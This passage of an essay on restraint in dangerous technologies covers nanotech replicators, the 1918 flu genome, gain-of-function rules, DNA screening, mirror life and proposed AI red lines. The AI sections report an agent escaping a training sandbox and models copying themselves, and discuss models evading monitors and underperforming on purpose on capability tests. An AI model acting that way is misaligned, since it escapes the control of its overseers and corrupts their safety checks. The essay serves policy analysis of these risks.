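Kurzweil's forecast and his remedy are consistent in civilian manufacturing. If competition rewards whatever works best, and factories work best without replicators, the race he predicted will push companies toward the design his rules allow, without a world government or many inspectors. In that case, his economic argument is a strong objection to banning nanotechnology but hardly an objection to banning replicators.

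Kurzweil's argument about competition conflicts with his own rules when applied to weapons. An army that gave up a useful replicator would fall behind one that didn't, just as a company that gave up nanotechnology would fall behind its competitors. Kurzweil used this reasoning against Joy but did not apply it to his own rules. Treating the rules as only professional ethics would not resolve the conflict, because engineers who work for armies would still have to refuse the work, and he considered it unrealistic to expect armies to do without that work.

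Kurzweil's reliance on defense is consistent with his view that relinquishment would not stop attackers, but it creates a timing problem. He told Congress that it was premature to develop specific defenses against nanotechnology, and compared this to defending against computer viruses before anyone had written one. By 2005 he also warned that people could not rely on trial and error when their survival was at stake. Both statements are sensible, but together they mean that defenders must do most of their work after they know what a replicator will look like and before anyone releases one. If technology accelerates as he predicted, they will have less time to do it.

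The defensive race could also undermine restraint where it works best, when manufacturers have nothing to gain by building a replicator. If the immune system needed defenders that copy themselves, as Kurzweil expected, governments would want to buy replicators, and honest manufacturers who previously had no reason to build them would compete for the contracts. Freitas's non-replicating defenders would avoid this, which is a reason to prefer them even if they turned out to be somewhat slower.

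## Genetics: from the 1918 flu genome to mirror life

Genetics is a better test of selective restraint than nanotechnology, because biologists already work with things that copy themselves. It also produced the one case in which Joy and Kurzweil jointly called for relinquishment.

### The request of October 2005

In early October 2005, American scientists reported in *Science* and *Nature* that they had finished sequencing the 1918 influenza virus and had rebuilt it. The 1918 pandemic had killed as many as 50 million people. The complete genome went into GenBank, a public database run by the US government, because *Science* required this for publication.

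Kurzweil first responded on his own. In an October 9 statement, published in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005), he asked the government to take the sequence down. Under his proposal, scientists could still see it if they needed it for their work, passed a security investigation and signed a promise of secrecy, with criminal penalties for breaking it. He also wanted Congress to keep similar data off government websites, but did not specify which data.

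The *New York Times* article that Kurzweil and Joy published eight days later is milder about enforcement. They called the release "extremely foolish" because the genome was "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction." They thought it more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb for two reasons. Making a virus requires no rare materials, whereas a bomb maker also needs plutonium or enriched uranium. A contagious virus could also kill tens of millions of people, while a bomb in a city might kill a million.

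They proposed that scientists publish what they had learned, such as which mutation might help explain the virus's virulence, and share the full sequence only with colleagues who gave "suitable security assurances." The article calls for international agreements among scientific organizations and does not mention criminal penalties or an act of Congress. The change may have been Joy's, since the proposal resembles the guilds he had suggested the year before. The two men also wanted "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defenses against natural and engineered viruses.

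The scientists had rebuilt the virus to find out why it was so deadly. Bird flu was then spreading in Asia, and they hoped the answer would help others recognize a dangerous strain before it caused a pandemic. They pointed out that existing drugs and vaccines offered some protection against the 1918 virus. A federal advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the work shortly before publication and voted unanimously to release it. In an editorial in *Science*, the biologist Phillip Sharp concluded that publication served both public health and national security. The journal's editors and the scientists acknowledged that terrorists could, in theory, use the information.

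Some people outside the field sided with Kurzweil and Joy. The bioethicists Caplan and McGee, in *Avian Flu is Lethal and Spreading. Recipe on Page 24*, asked why a leading journal would print such a recipe where enemies could read it. The Foresight Institute remarked that the same argument would one day apply to artificial molecular machines. A hostile blog post, Bouphonia's *Ray Kurzweil* (2005), objected that designs for atomic bombs were already easy to find and that pandemic flu would make a poor weapon. The first objection overlooks that a bomb also requires scarce material such as plutonium. The second is reasonable for an army, whose own country would catch the disease, but it does not address the lone malicious individual of Joy's *Wired* essay.

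No known attack has used the sequence in the 21 years since. That is reassuring, but it is little evidence of how much harm such an attack would have done. The proposed compromise also had a weakness. "Insight" and "recipe" are harder to separate than the article implies, because a finding about what makes a virus deadly can interest an attacker as much as a sequence does.

In any case, nobody could have granted the request, because GenBank exchanges its data daily with databases in Europe and Japan, and the researchers had been publishing the virus's genes one after another since the late 1990s. Kurzweil and Joy conceded that un-publishing the genome was "a bit like trying to gather the horses back into the barn." In his own statement, Kurzweil had added that people should try to do that. In the joint article, he and Joy only hope that defenses will be ready in time.

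Both men had thus settled on withholding a publication, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a field. Kurzweil had done this himself in the 1980s by leaving engineered germs out of his first book, and Joy had said in 2004 that there might have to be secrets. Neither asked scientists to stop reconstructing old viruses, although a rebuilt virus can escape from a laboratory.

A ban on publishing certain sequences does poorly against the conditions for a usable line because violations become visible too late. Anyone can see when a journal has broken the ban, but by then the damage is permanent. The ban therefore has to work before publication, when only the researchers, their funders, the reviewers and the editors know about the work. In 2005 nearly all of them favored release, so the ban also lacked support from the people it would have burdened.

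### A second attempt at withholding

Six years later, American officials tried something very close to the Joy–Kurzweil compromise on unpublished results. Teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had each altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December 2011 the same advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the methods. Officials were to find a way to share the rest with people who needed it.

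They never managed to set up a system for giving selected researchers and health officials access. Someone would have had to decide who qualified across dozens of countries, and no organization had that job. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored full publication. The board reversed its position in March after seeing revised papers, and the two journals published them that spring and summer.

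The failure of 2012 is more informative than that of 2005 because this time the dangerous information had not yet been released. Withholding it might work if a vetting system existed before the result did. Kurzweil and Joy had called for agreements on such vetting, and scientific organizations had six years to write them.

### From pauses to a prohibition

While the argument over the papers continued, flu researchers also paused the experiments. Gain-of-function research is the usual name for work that gives a pathogen new abilities, and the United States spent the next fourteen years trying to decide which parts of it to allow:

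- January 2012: Leading flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments like the ferret studies. It lasted about a year.
- 2012 and 2014: The government told its funding agencies, and then universities, to review certain kinds of experiment on a short list of dangerous agents.
- October 2014: The White House paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects one at a time.
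- May 2024: Officials merged the earlier rules into a single policy, to take effect a year later.
- May 5, 2025: One day before that date, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy.
- July 20, 2026: The White House approved the new policy.

Before 2025, U.S. policy either paused dangerous gain-of-function research temporarily or set conditions on it. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the new policy the first "explicit prohibition" of such research.

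The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance," a position close to Joy's in 2000. It bars federal funding for research that aims at, or runs a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread or resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. The government will therefore no longer fund reconstruction of the 1918 virus, which Joy and Kurzweil did not oppose, but the genome sequence they wanted to keep secret is still public.

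Research that might lead to one of the seven outcomes falls into a second category, and an independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. The applicant has to show how the laboratory will keep the project from turning into the forbidden kind. If the project becomes forbidden research anyway, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

Unlike the nanotechnologists' voluntary rules, this policy can be enforced. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under it, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers. A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Most academic biologists' careers could not survive that, so even a modest chance of an audit should deter violations.

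The policy's weakness is its definition of a forbidden experiment. Earlier rules relied partly on lists of agents, which are crude but easy to check. The new policy replaces the lists with a judgment of risk, defining a forbidden experiment as one that "could result in significant negative societal consequences." Under a footnote, officials should weigh those consequences against the value of new medicines. Although the policy's title suggests that it will stop some research, a rule that depends on weighing consequences works more like an ordinary review than like the ban on blinding lasers.

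Even scientists who supported tighter control objected to this vagueness. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report from *Science*, says that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for stricter rules, thought the policy could be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials applied it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expected it to scare people away from infectious disease research in general. She added that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The Australian mousepox experiment is an example of such an unpredicted result.

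The 2025 suspensions suggest that the worry about overly broad bans is justified. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some of the others studied antibodies without using a pathogen. The American Society for Microbiology warned that such bans would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should instead pay for safer facilities and training.

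These complaints don't show that every line would be unworkable. A rule against rebuilding extinct pathogens is short, and a scientist can tell in advance whether a project would break it. The other outcomes are matters of degree, and biologists who study how a virus adapts to drugs may come close to several of them while doing useful work.

The other gap is in privately funded research. A university that takes any federal funds for the life sciences must report dangerous work paid for by others, but a company with no federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, closing this gap will take further legislation. Joy had expected companies to do most of the dangerous research, so he would have considered this a serious omission.

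In late 2026 the system was still incomplete. The policy gives two deadlines for the agencies' detailed guidance, 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, which fall in mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. The suspensions of 2025 stay in force until the agencies have issued that guidance and set up the reviews. The NIH is also replacing the gene-splicing rules that followed Asilomar. Its August 2026 draft, in *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend the rules from altered genes to all biological hazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research.

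### Screening DNA orders

Even if nobody can withdraw a published sequence, governments can still monitor who turns sequences into DNA. In 2005 the policy analyst Jonathan Tucker told *Nature*, in a remark Kurzweil quoted, "Anyone can order DNA to be made to a certain sequence." Most laboratories buy such DNA from specialized companies, which can refuse orders.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American system as a series of reactions to events. Chemists synthesized the polio virus in 2002, which alarmed people in the industry, and by the mid-2000s private groups had written software that DNA makers could use voluntarily to check orders. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within three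 months. They finished on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization, explains the new rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A laboratory with a federal grant may buy synthetic DNA or RNA only from a certified supplier. The supplier verifies the customer's identity and runs each order above a minimum length through a screening program. If the program flags a sequence linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, it alerts federal authorities such as the FBI. Suppliers keep their records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory must refuse a job until a screening program authorizes it, except for limited offline use.

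The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of worrying sequences and test programs and suppliers by trying to get past them. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance, much as companies scored themselves under the Foresight guidelines. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

Screening meets the conditions for a usable line better than the ban on dangerous research does. Software compares each order with a list, so no one has to predict how an experiment will turn out. Legitimate researchers keep nearly all the benefits, since most orders pass. Screening works only as long as making a virus requires a DNA supplier or a machine to make the DNA, as well as knowledge.

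*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, describes gaps that critics still found in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed it but thought that a determined buyer could exploit the minimum length. Gronvall noted that it covers newly sold DNA machines but not the many already in use, and that screening does nothing about ways of altering organisms without synthetic DNA. She also wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals, a modest version of the defense program that Joy and Kurzweil had requested. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered mandatory checks real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to carry them out.

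The rules again apply only to people who take federal research money. A supplier with purely private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a supplier that does screen has to compete with it on price. This is a small-scale version of the race problem, and it explains why DNA makers have asked Congress to regulate them. Executives of American DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, published as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A law that covered every supplier would remove the price advantage of skipping the checks, at least inside the American market. Both houses of Congress had bills before them in November 2026, but neither had become law.

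Foreign suppliers are harder to regulate. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have started similar efforts. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign companies will screen their orders to keep American customers. The gene-splicing rules reached private companies in much the same way, through license agreements.

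*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even supporters of screening therefore expect gaps, since up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen properly if these goals were met. An attacker who knew which suppliers those were would order from them, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from finding out. This complicates the condition that outsiders must be able to tell when someone has crossed the line, because inspectors need to know which suppliers are careless, but publishing the list would help attackers.

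### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, are the case that most resembles gray goo. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and living things use almost exclusively one form of each. DNA, for example, is built from right-handed sugars, and proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

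In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They asked funders not to support attempts. Antibodies, antibiotics, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check all depend on molecular shape, and the scientists feared that these defenses might not work on a mirror organism. It could then spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had held a grant to work toward mirror cells and had given up the work.

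Such an organism might come close to Drexler's gray goo without nanotechnology. Like any bacterium, it would count as an autonomous replicator under the Foresight definition. If the 38 scientists are right that it could replicate outdoors, it would also break the rule against replication in a natural environment that Kurzweil endorsed in 2000.

Not everyone is convinced by the warnings about mirror life. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, Cara (2026) asked several experts about the danger. One was "terrified" of an escape, while another dismissed the threat because "no one's ever come close to making mirror life." Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, said that the step from mirror molecules to a living organism was enormous and that nobody knew whether the result could survive outside carefully controlled conditions. These doubts are good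 reasons to question a confident forecast of disaster, but weaker reasons to build a mirror organism to find out, since a mistake could not be undone.

Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying to make mirror life, and that experts expect the remaining technical obstacles to take 10 to 30 years to overcome. The European Union, the United States and China have all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to make mirror life was growing, and that further progress could enable a wider range of people to attempt it.

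A ban on the finished organism is about as clear as a biological rule can be, because chemists can measure handedness and an inspector with a sample would not have to judge anyone's intentions. Finding the sample is harder. Nield (2026) reported in November, in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, on a possible method of detection. It would help with monitoring but would probably come into use after someone had already made the organism.

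Obeying the ban also means giving up little. Drug developers want mirror versions of proteins and smaller molecules because these last longer in the body and provoke fewer immune reactions, but chemists can make many of them without a living cell. A mirror bacterium might one day produce them more cheaply, and the ban would rule out that possible saving. Armies have little reason to want an organism that would infect their own side, and researchers have no careers or products that depend on it. Biologists are thus in nearly the same position as nanotechnologists were when they promised not to build replicators, except that some of the people making this promise might otherwise have built a mirror bacterium.

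They disagree about how early to stop. Some biologists make mirror molecules for medicine, and others are trying to assemble ordinary cells from scratch. Neither line of research is dangerous alone, but at the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an international group of experts, warned that together they could make the final step to a mirror cell much easier. If scientists ban only the organism, that step may become small enough for a reckless laboratory to take in secret, but banning the work leading up to it would mean losing useful drugs and basic research. Kurzweil's picture of nanotechnology as a long series of harmless steps fits mirror biology well.

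By late 2026 one country had made a limited version of the scientists' call official policy. A footnote to the American policy of July 2026 adds the creation of mirror organisms to the research the government will not fund, though it is unclear from the footnote which earlier steps it covers. Some scientists considered even that restriction premature. No government had made the work illegal, so a privately funded laboratory could still attempt it.

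## Robotics and AI: the field without a dividing line

A chemist can tell a mirror bacterium from an ordinary one by testing its molecules. Neither Joy nor Kurzweil proposed a comparable test for dangerous AI, although both included AI in the R of GNR and Kurzweil considered it the greatest of the three dangers. His two rules of 2000 covered only physical machines that copy themselves. By 2005 he had concluded that no safeguard of that kind would work against strong AI, his term for AI at or above human level.

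### Why Kurzweil's safeguards stopped at nanotechnology

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil observed that the broadcast architecture restrains nanobots only because they are not intelligent. An intelligent machine that had to wait for copying instructions could steal them or write its own. He argued more generally that "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent" whatever a lesser intelligence devises.

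Near the end of his chapter on danger, Kurzweil listed defenses against GNR, including more money for antiviral drugs, random blood tests to catch unknown germs, and stronger policing. He admitted that these would be inadequate against hostile AI. His proposal for that danger, which he acknowledged was vague, was to encourage liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity, in the hope that the AI a society produced would reflect them.

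Kurzweil had considered a more technical answer from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wanted to design what he called "friendly AI," a system that would keep supporting human values even after it had rewritten itself. Nobody could call such a system back to fix it, so Yudkowsky thought the first design must contain "zero nonrecoverable errors." Kurzweil found this work useful but did not believe anyone could yet guarantee the result.

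This gap also weakens Kurzweil's plans for nanotechnology, because he expected strong AI to keep the defenses ahead of hostile nanobots. The chapter closes with an invented conversation in which Ned Ludd, the legendary breaker of textile machines, points out that this assumes the AI is on our side, and Kurzweil's character agrees.

### The merger argument

Kurzweil did have an argument for relying on values, though he scattered it over several pages. It runs as follows:

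1. Strong AI is inevitable, because many separate projects in brain research, software and computing are leading to it.
2. No safeguard that people design will hold against a machine more intelligent than they are.
3. In an open market, each small step toward strong AI has to win acceptance, so the technology comes to embody widely held values.
4. People will build AI into their own bodies and brains, so it "will reflect our values because it will be us."
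5. The best way to influence strong AI is therefore to keep the market open and to strengthen good values in the society that produces it.

The claim of inevitability is his old argument from competition, which is weaker about any particular machine than about technology in general.

His claim about safeguards is too strong as worded. A brilliant mathematician locked in a bank vault can't get out any more easily than anyone else. But people want AI to do useful work, which means connecting it to software that may have flaws and to people it may be able to persuade. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that an AI agent escaped from a sandbox meant to isolate it during training, and that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 as a result. One escape does not justify "always," but it does make the worry practical.

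If the claim is true, it also weakens Kurzweil's conclusion, because the values that people instill in AI are the product of a lesser intelligence too, and a greater one might revise them. He partly conceded this. He expected the period of merged intelligence to eventually give way to a "postbiological era," and wrote only that "it is to be hoped" that human values would remain influential.

The claim about markets is the weakest. Customers tend to reject products that harm them, once they notice, but they are much less likely to reject products that harm other people. Drivers bought leaded gasoline for decades. Armies are also customers, and they may want exactly the abilities that everyone else fears. Joy had quoted a harsher objection in *Wired*, from Hans Moravec's book on robots. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, superior robots would compete for matter, energy and space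 until people could no longer afford to live. He compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after mammals from the north crossed the new land bridge at Panama. Moravec thought that governments might support people for a long while by taxing the robot industries, but a tax relies on coercion, not market acceptance.

Kurzweil expected the merger of humans and machines to be under way by the 2020s. In late 2026, a small number of patients had experimental brain implants, while the most capable AI systems ran in data centers and nearly everyone used them through a phone or computer. Powerful AI has arrived well before any general merger, so the merger cannot make it safe in the meantime.

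Part of the claim is also true only by definition. Kurzweil counted any intelligence derived from human civilization as "still human." On that definition, strong AI "will be us" even if it kills everyone now alive. Joy used "human" in the ordinary sense, and doubted that people who had downloaded themselves into machines would be human in any way we understand.

### "But which of us?"

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, liked the book but thought it failed on this point. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) answered "it will be us" with "But which of us?" He thought the wealthy and powerful would merge with AI first and then decide whether others could. Without regulation, he expected AI to extend existing military and economic competition until people differed more from each other in intelligence than they now differ from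 their pets. He wanted the public to hear about this and choose before it happened.

Hibbard also thought that Kurzweil's argument proved too much. By the same reasoning, nuclear weapons would reflect our values and need no regulation, because "we" build and control them. Yet nobody would have preferred an open market in nuclear weapons to the secretive government programs that Kurzweil warned against. That same month, Kurzweil and Joy had asked scientists to keep the 1918 flu genome out of public view. Hibbard asked why, if secrecy was right for a virus, an open market was right for something more dangerous.

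Kurzweil could reply that the dangers differ in how easily a government can contain them. Bomb materials are scarce, and a genome is a single document. Strong AI, as he described it, was emerging from many projects on ordinary computers, and he thought secretive control would only drive some of them underground. This was a good reply to the comparison with nuclear weapons in 2005, but it is weaker now because training the most advanced models takes huge data centers full of specialized chips, which few companies can afford and none can easily hide. It also doesn't address Hibbard's main request, which was for "collectively agreed regulations." Those can be public, and Kurzweil's warning was about secret programs.

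Hibbard also answered the claim about circumvention. He argued that greater intelligence will get around a barrier only if it wants to, so designers should build AI that does not want to. In case someone built AI that did, he proposed compliant AIs that would help to detect and eliminate it, much as Kurzweil proposed defensive nanobots. This answer correctly identifies the gap in Kurzweil's reasoning, since a mind has no obvious motive to escape its own values. But it replaces the problem of building a barrier with that of knowing what a system wants, and Hibbard admitted that the defenses would be very difficult. He argued that people had to solve the problem anyway, and Kurzweil took the same attitude to engineered viruses.

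### Joy's missing boundary

Joy didn't draw a line in robotics either. He thought that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be "only a small step to a robot species," meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves. That suggests a possible rule allowing engineers to build intelligent robots but not ones able to build others, though Joy never proposed it. His examples of what to limit were self-replicating nanotechnology and the genomes of dangerous germs.

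The rule would have left out much of the danger in any case, because an AI program can copy itself to another computer without the metal, motors and something like a factory that a robot would need. Joy, who had worked on computer networks for 25 years, knew that software could spread out of control, but he regarded this as a nuisance that at worst disabled a machine or took down a network. That fairly described the viruses of 2000, but it does not fit a program that can plan, write software and deceive people.

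Joy saw that his own work on computers might help create the tools for a technology that might replace humanity, and he wrote that this made him "very uncomfortable." But he did not ask for limits on computers.

### The request for a pause

The open letter of March 2023 proposing a six-month pause in AI training gave Kurzweil a specific proposal to judge. According to Fortune (2023), the letter called for laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The laboratories would have given up half a year of progress at the frontier. One of them might have hidden a training run for a while, but selling the result would have exposed it.

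When Kurzweil declined to sign, he largely repeated his case against Joy. He cited "tremendous benefits" in medicine, education and renewable energy where he had cited cancer patients in 2000, and a "coordination problem" where he had warned of economic suicide.

That case did not quite fit the letter, because the signers had asked for much less than Kurzweil took Joy to want in 2000. They proposed to stop one kind of training for a limited time and leave the rest of AI research alone. This resembled the gene-splicing moratorium, and in 2005 Kurzweil had accepted such pauses if they were "well-defined and targeted." His better objection was therefore that the pause was badly defined, since the signers gave no scale for "more powerful than GPT-4." Still, only a handful of companies could have trained such a system, and each would have known whether it was trying to.

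Kurzweil also offered no narrower rule as an alternative, though he had given Joy one. The closest he came was mentioning that he had helped write guidelines at a 2017 conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met. One of these requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI that can rapidly improve or copy itself, but does not prohibit such AI. If greater intelligence always circumvents such measures, as Kurzweil wrote in 2005, they would fail against the systems that made them necessary. He may have changed his mind or been thinking of weaker AI, but he did not explain which.

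More than 30,000 people signed the letter, and no leading laboratory paused. This fits Kurzweil's view of competition but doesn't really test it, since none of them stopped and then fell behind. OpenAI's 2026 pause is better evidence. Constantin quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost," which supports Kurzweil, but the company stopped anyway when it thought the danger was immediate.

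### Later attempts to draw a line

Scientists, legislators and AI companies have since proposed several boundaries of their own.

| Proposal | What developers would give up | How others might notice a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | AI able to copy or improve itself without human approval, among other things | Tests before release; unexplained copies on outside computers |
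| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Whatever governments agree to forbid, with self-replication as one suggestion | Depends on the lines they choose |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, systems with "precursor" traits, and advanced development during a pause | Large training runs; tests for the traits |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement, favored by Greg Casar | AI that builds better AI | Mainly reports from inside the laboratory |
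| Altman and Brockman's limits, November 2026 | Models above an agreed level, until safeguards are ready | A score that laboratories measure in a common way |

The Beijing statement came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, among them Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. They returned to self-replication, the dividing line used in 2000. But companies routinely run thousands of copies of one model to serve their customers, and a plain ban on copying would shut that business down. The scientists therefore objected only to AI that could copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance."

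Even so, the line may be in the wrong place. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two freely available language models some software tools and access to their own files. One model started a separate running copy of itself in half of the trials, and the other did so in nine-tenths. If that counts as "able", developers had already crossed the line with fairly ordinary models. Such copies are limited by the need for computers to run on. The largest models depend on racks of specialized chips, much as a safer replicator would depend on an artificial vitamin, though smaller models need far less. An inspector would probably learn more from checking which computers a model can reach than from testing whether it can copy a file.

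More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures backed the 2025 call, launched during the United Nations General Assembly. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them firmly. Besides a ban on self-replication, they suggested forbidding AI that people could not shut down and keeping AI out of nuclear command. The nuclear restriction is the easiest to state because it rules out one use of AI, not the technology itself. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

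### Banning superintelligence or self-improvement

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in the bill they introduced in September 2026, which has not become law. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability, and there is no agreed way to recognize it before it exists. The bill therefore draws the line earlier, at a list of precursor traits that can be tested for, which means the ban covers more AI. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. The accompanying pause in advanced development would be simpler to police, because large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders can measure. This is the choice Joy faced between a broad rule that inspectors can check and a narrow one that developers can accept. As an American law, the bill would also leave foreign laboratories free to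 continue.

Casar's narrower priority for the next Congress is a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI and the improved version repeats the process. The ban would target the step that many researchers fear most and leave existing products on the market. But companies would do the forbidden work on their own computers, and outsiders might notice only that new models were arriving faster, so Joy's whistleblowers would matter more here than his inspectors.

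The boundary is also blurred because engineers at AI companies already use AI to write code and plan experiments. A ban could require a person to approve each change, but a tired engineer who accepts a hundred changes a day provides little supervision. Using AI to develop AI is perhaps the hardest item in the table for a competitor to give up, because a better way of making products gives a company a series of advantages rather than just one. The temptation to cheat would therefore grow with time.

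### Agreed limits on capability

Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, once sounded much like Kurzweil. In a 2023 post on governing superintelligence, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime," and that even this might not work. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman still credited competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. But they now wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough.

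Their reason is close to Kurzweil's concession, but they drew the opposite conclusion from it. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." If safeguards fail above a certain level of intelligence, developers can go past that level and rely on good values, as Kurzweil proposed, or stay below it until the safeguards improve. The second course gives up less than a permanent ban, since the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities advance.

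The proposal is also unfinished. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check on the laboratories, or what would happen to one that broke the rules. They tied the first limit only to whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is reasonable until somebody sets a numerical limit, although requiring safeguards first would at least tell a laboratory when to stop. On the question of who would check, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI had called that June for an international organization able to coordinate a slowdown, but governments would still have to create it.

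OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by the company's chief scientist, proposed it as a common metric and published OpenAI's own results. Perplexity follows from a quantity called loss:

- L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)
- perplexity = e^L

Here N is the number of words (strictly, word fragments) in a test text, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first word, and so on. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.30 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. A better model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a lower loss, about 2.08, and a lower perplexity, 8.

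Unlike most proposed lines for AI, this one lets a laboratory watch the loss during pretraining and stop before reaching the limit. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But in his December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

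凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thought the number would be easy to manipulate, because a laboratory could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Independent auditors with access to the training might catch this, but self-reported scores would have the same weakness as the Foresight checklists. A limit on pretraining alone could also make the permitted work more dangerous. Kaplan objected that it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to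 produce unintended behavior. Anthropic had evidence that faulty exercises in this kind of training had contributed to some recent incidents.

He proposed also tracking the finished model's ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, alongside loss. These measures would have ranked o3 correctly. They are harder to use as a limit, because a laboratory has to train a model before it can test it, and so may discover only afterward that it has crossed the line. A model that is good at evading monitors might also do badly on purpose on tests of that ability. The scientists in Beijing had tried to cover this case with a separate red line against AI that consistently misleads its designers or regulators about what it can do.
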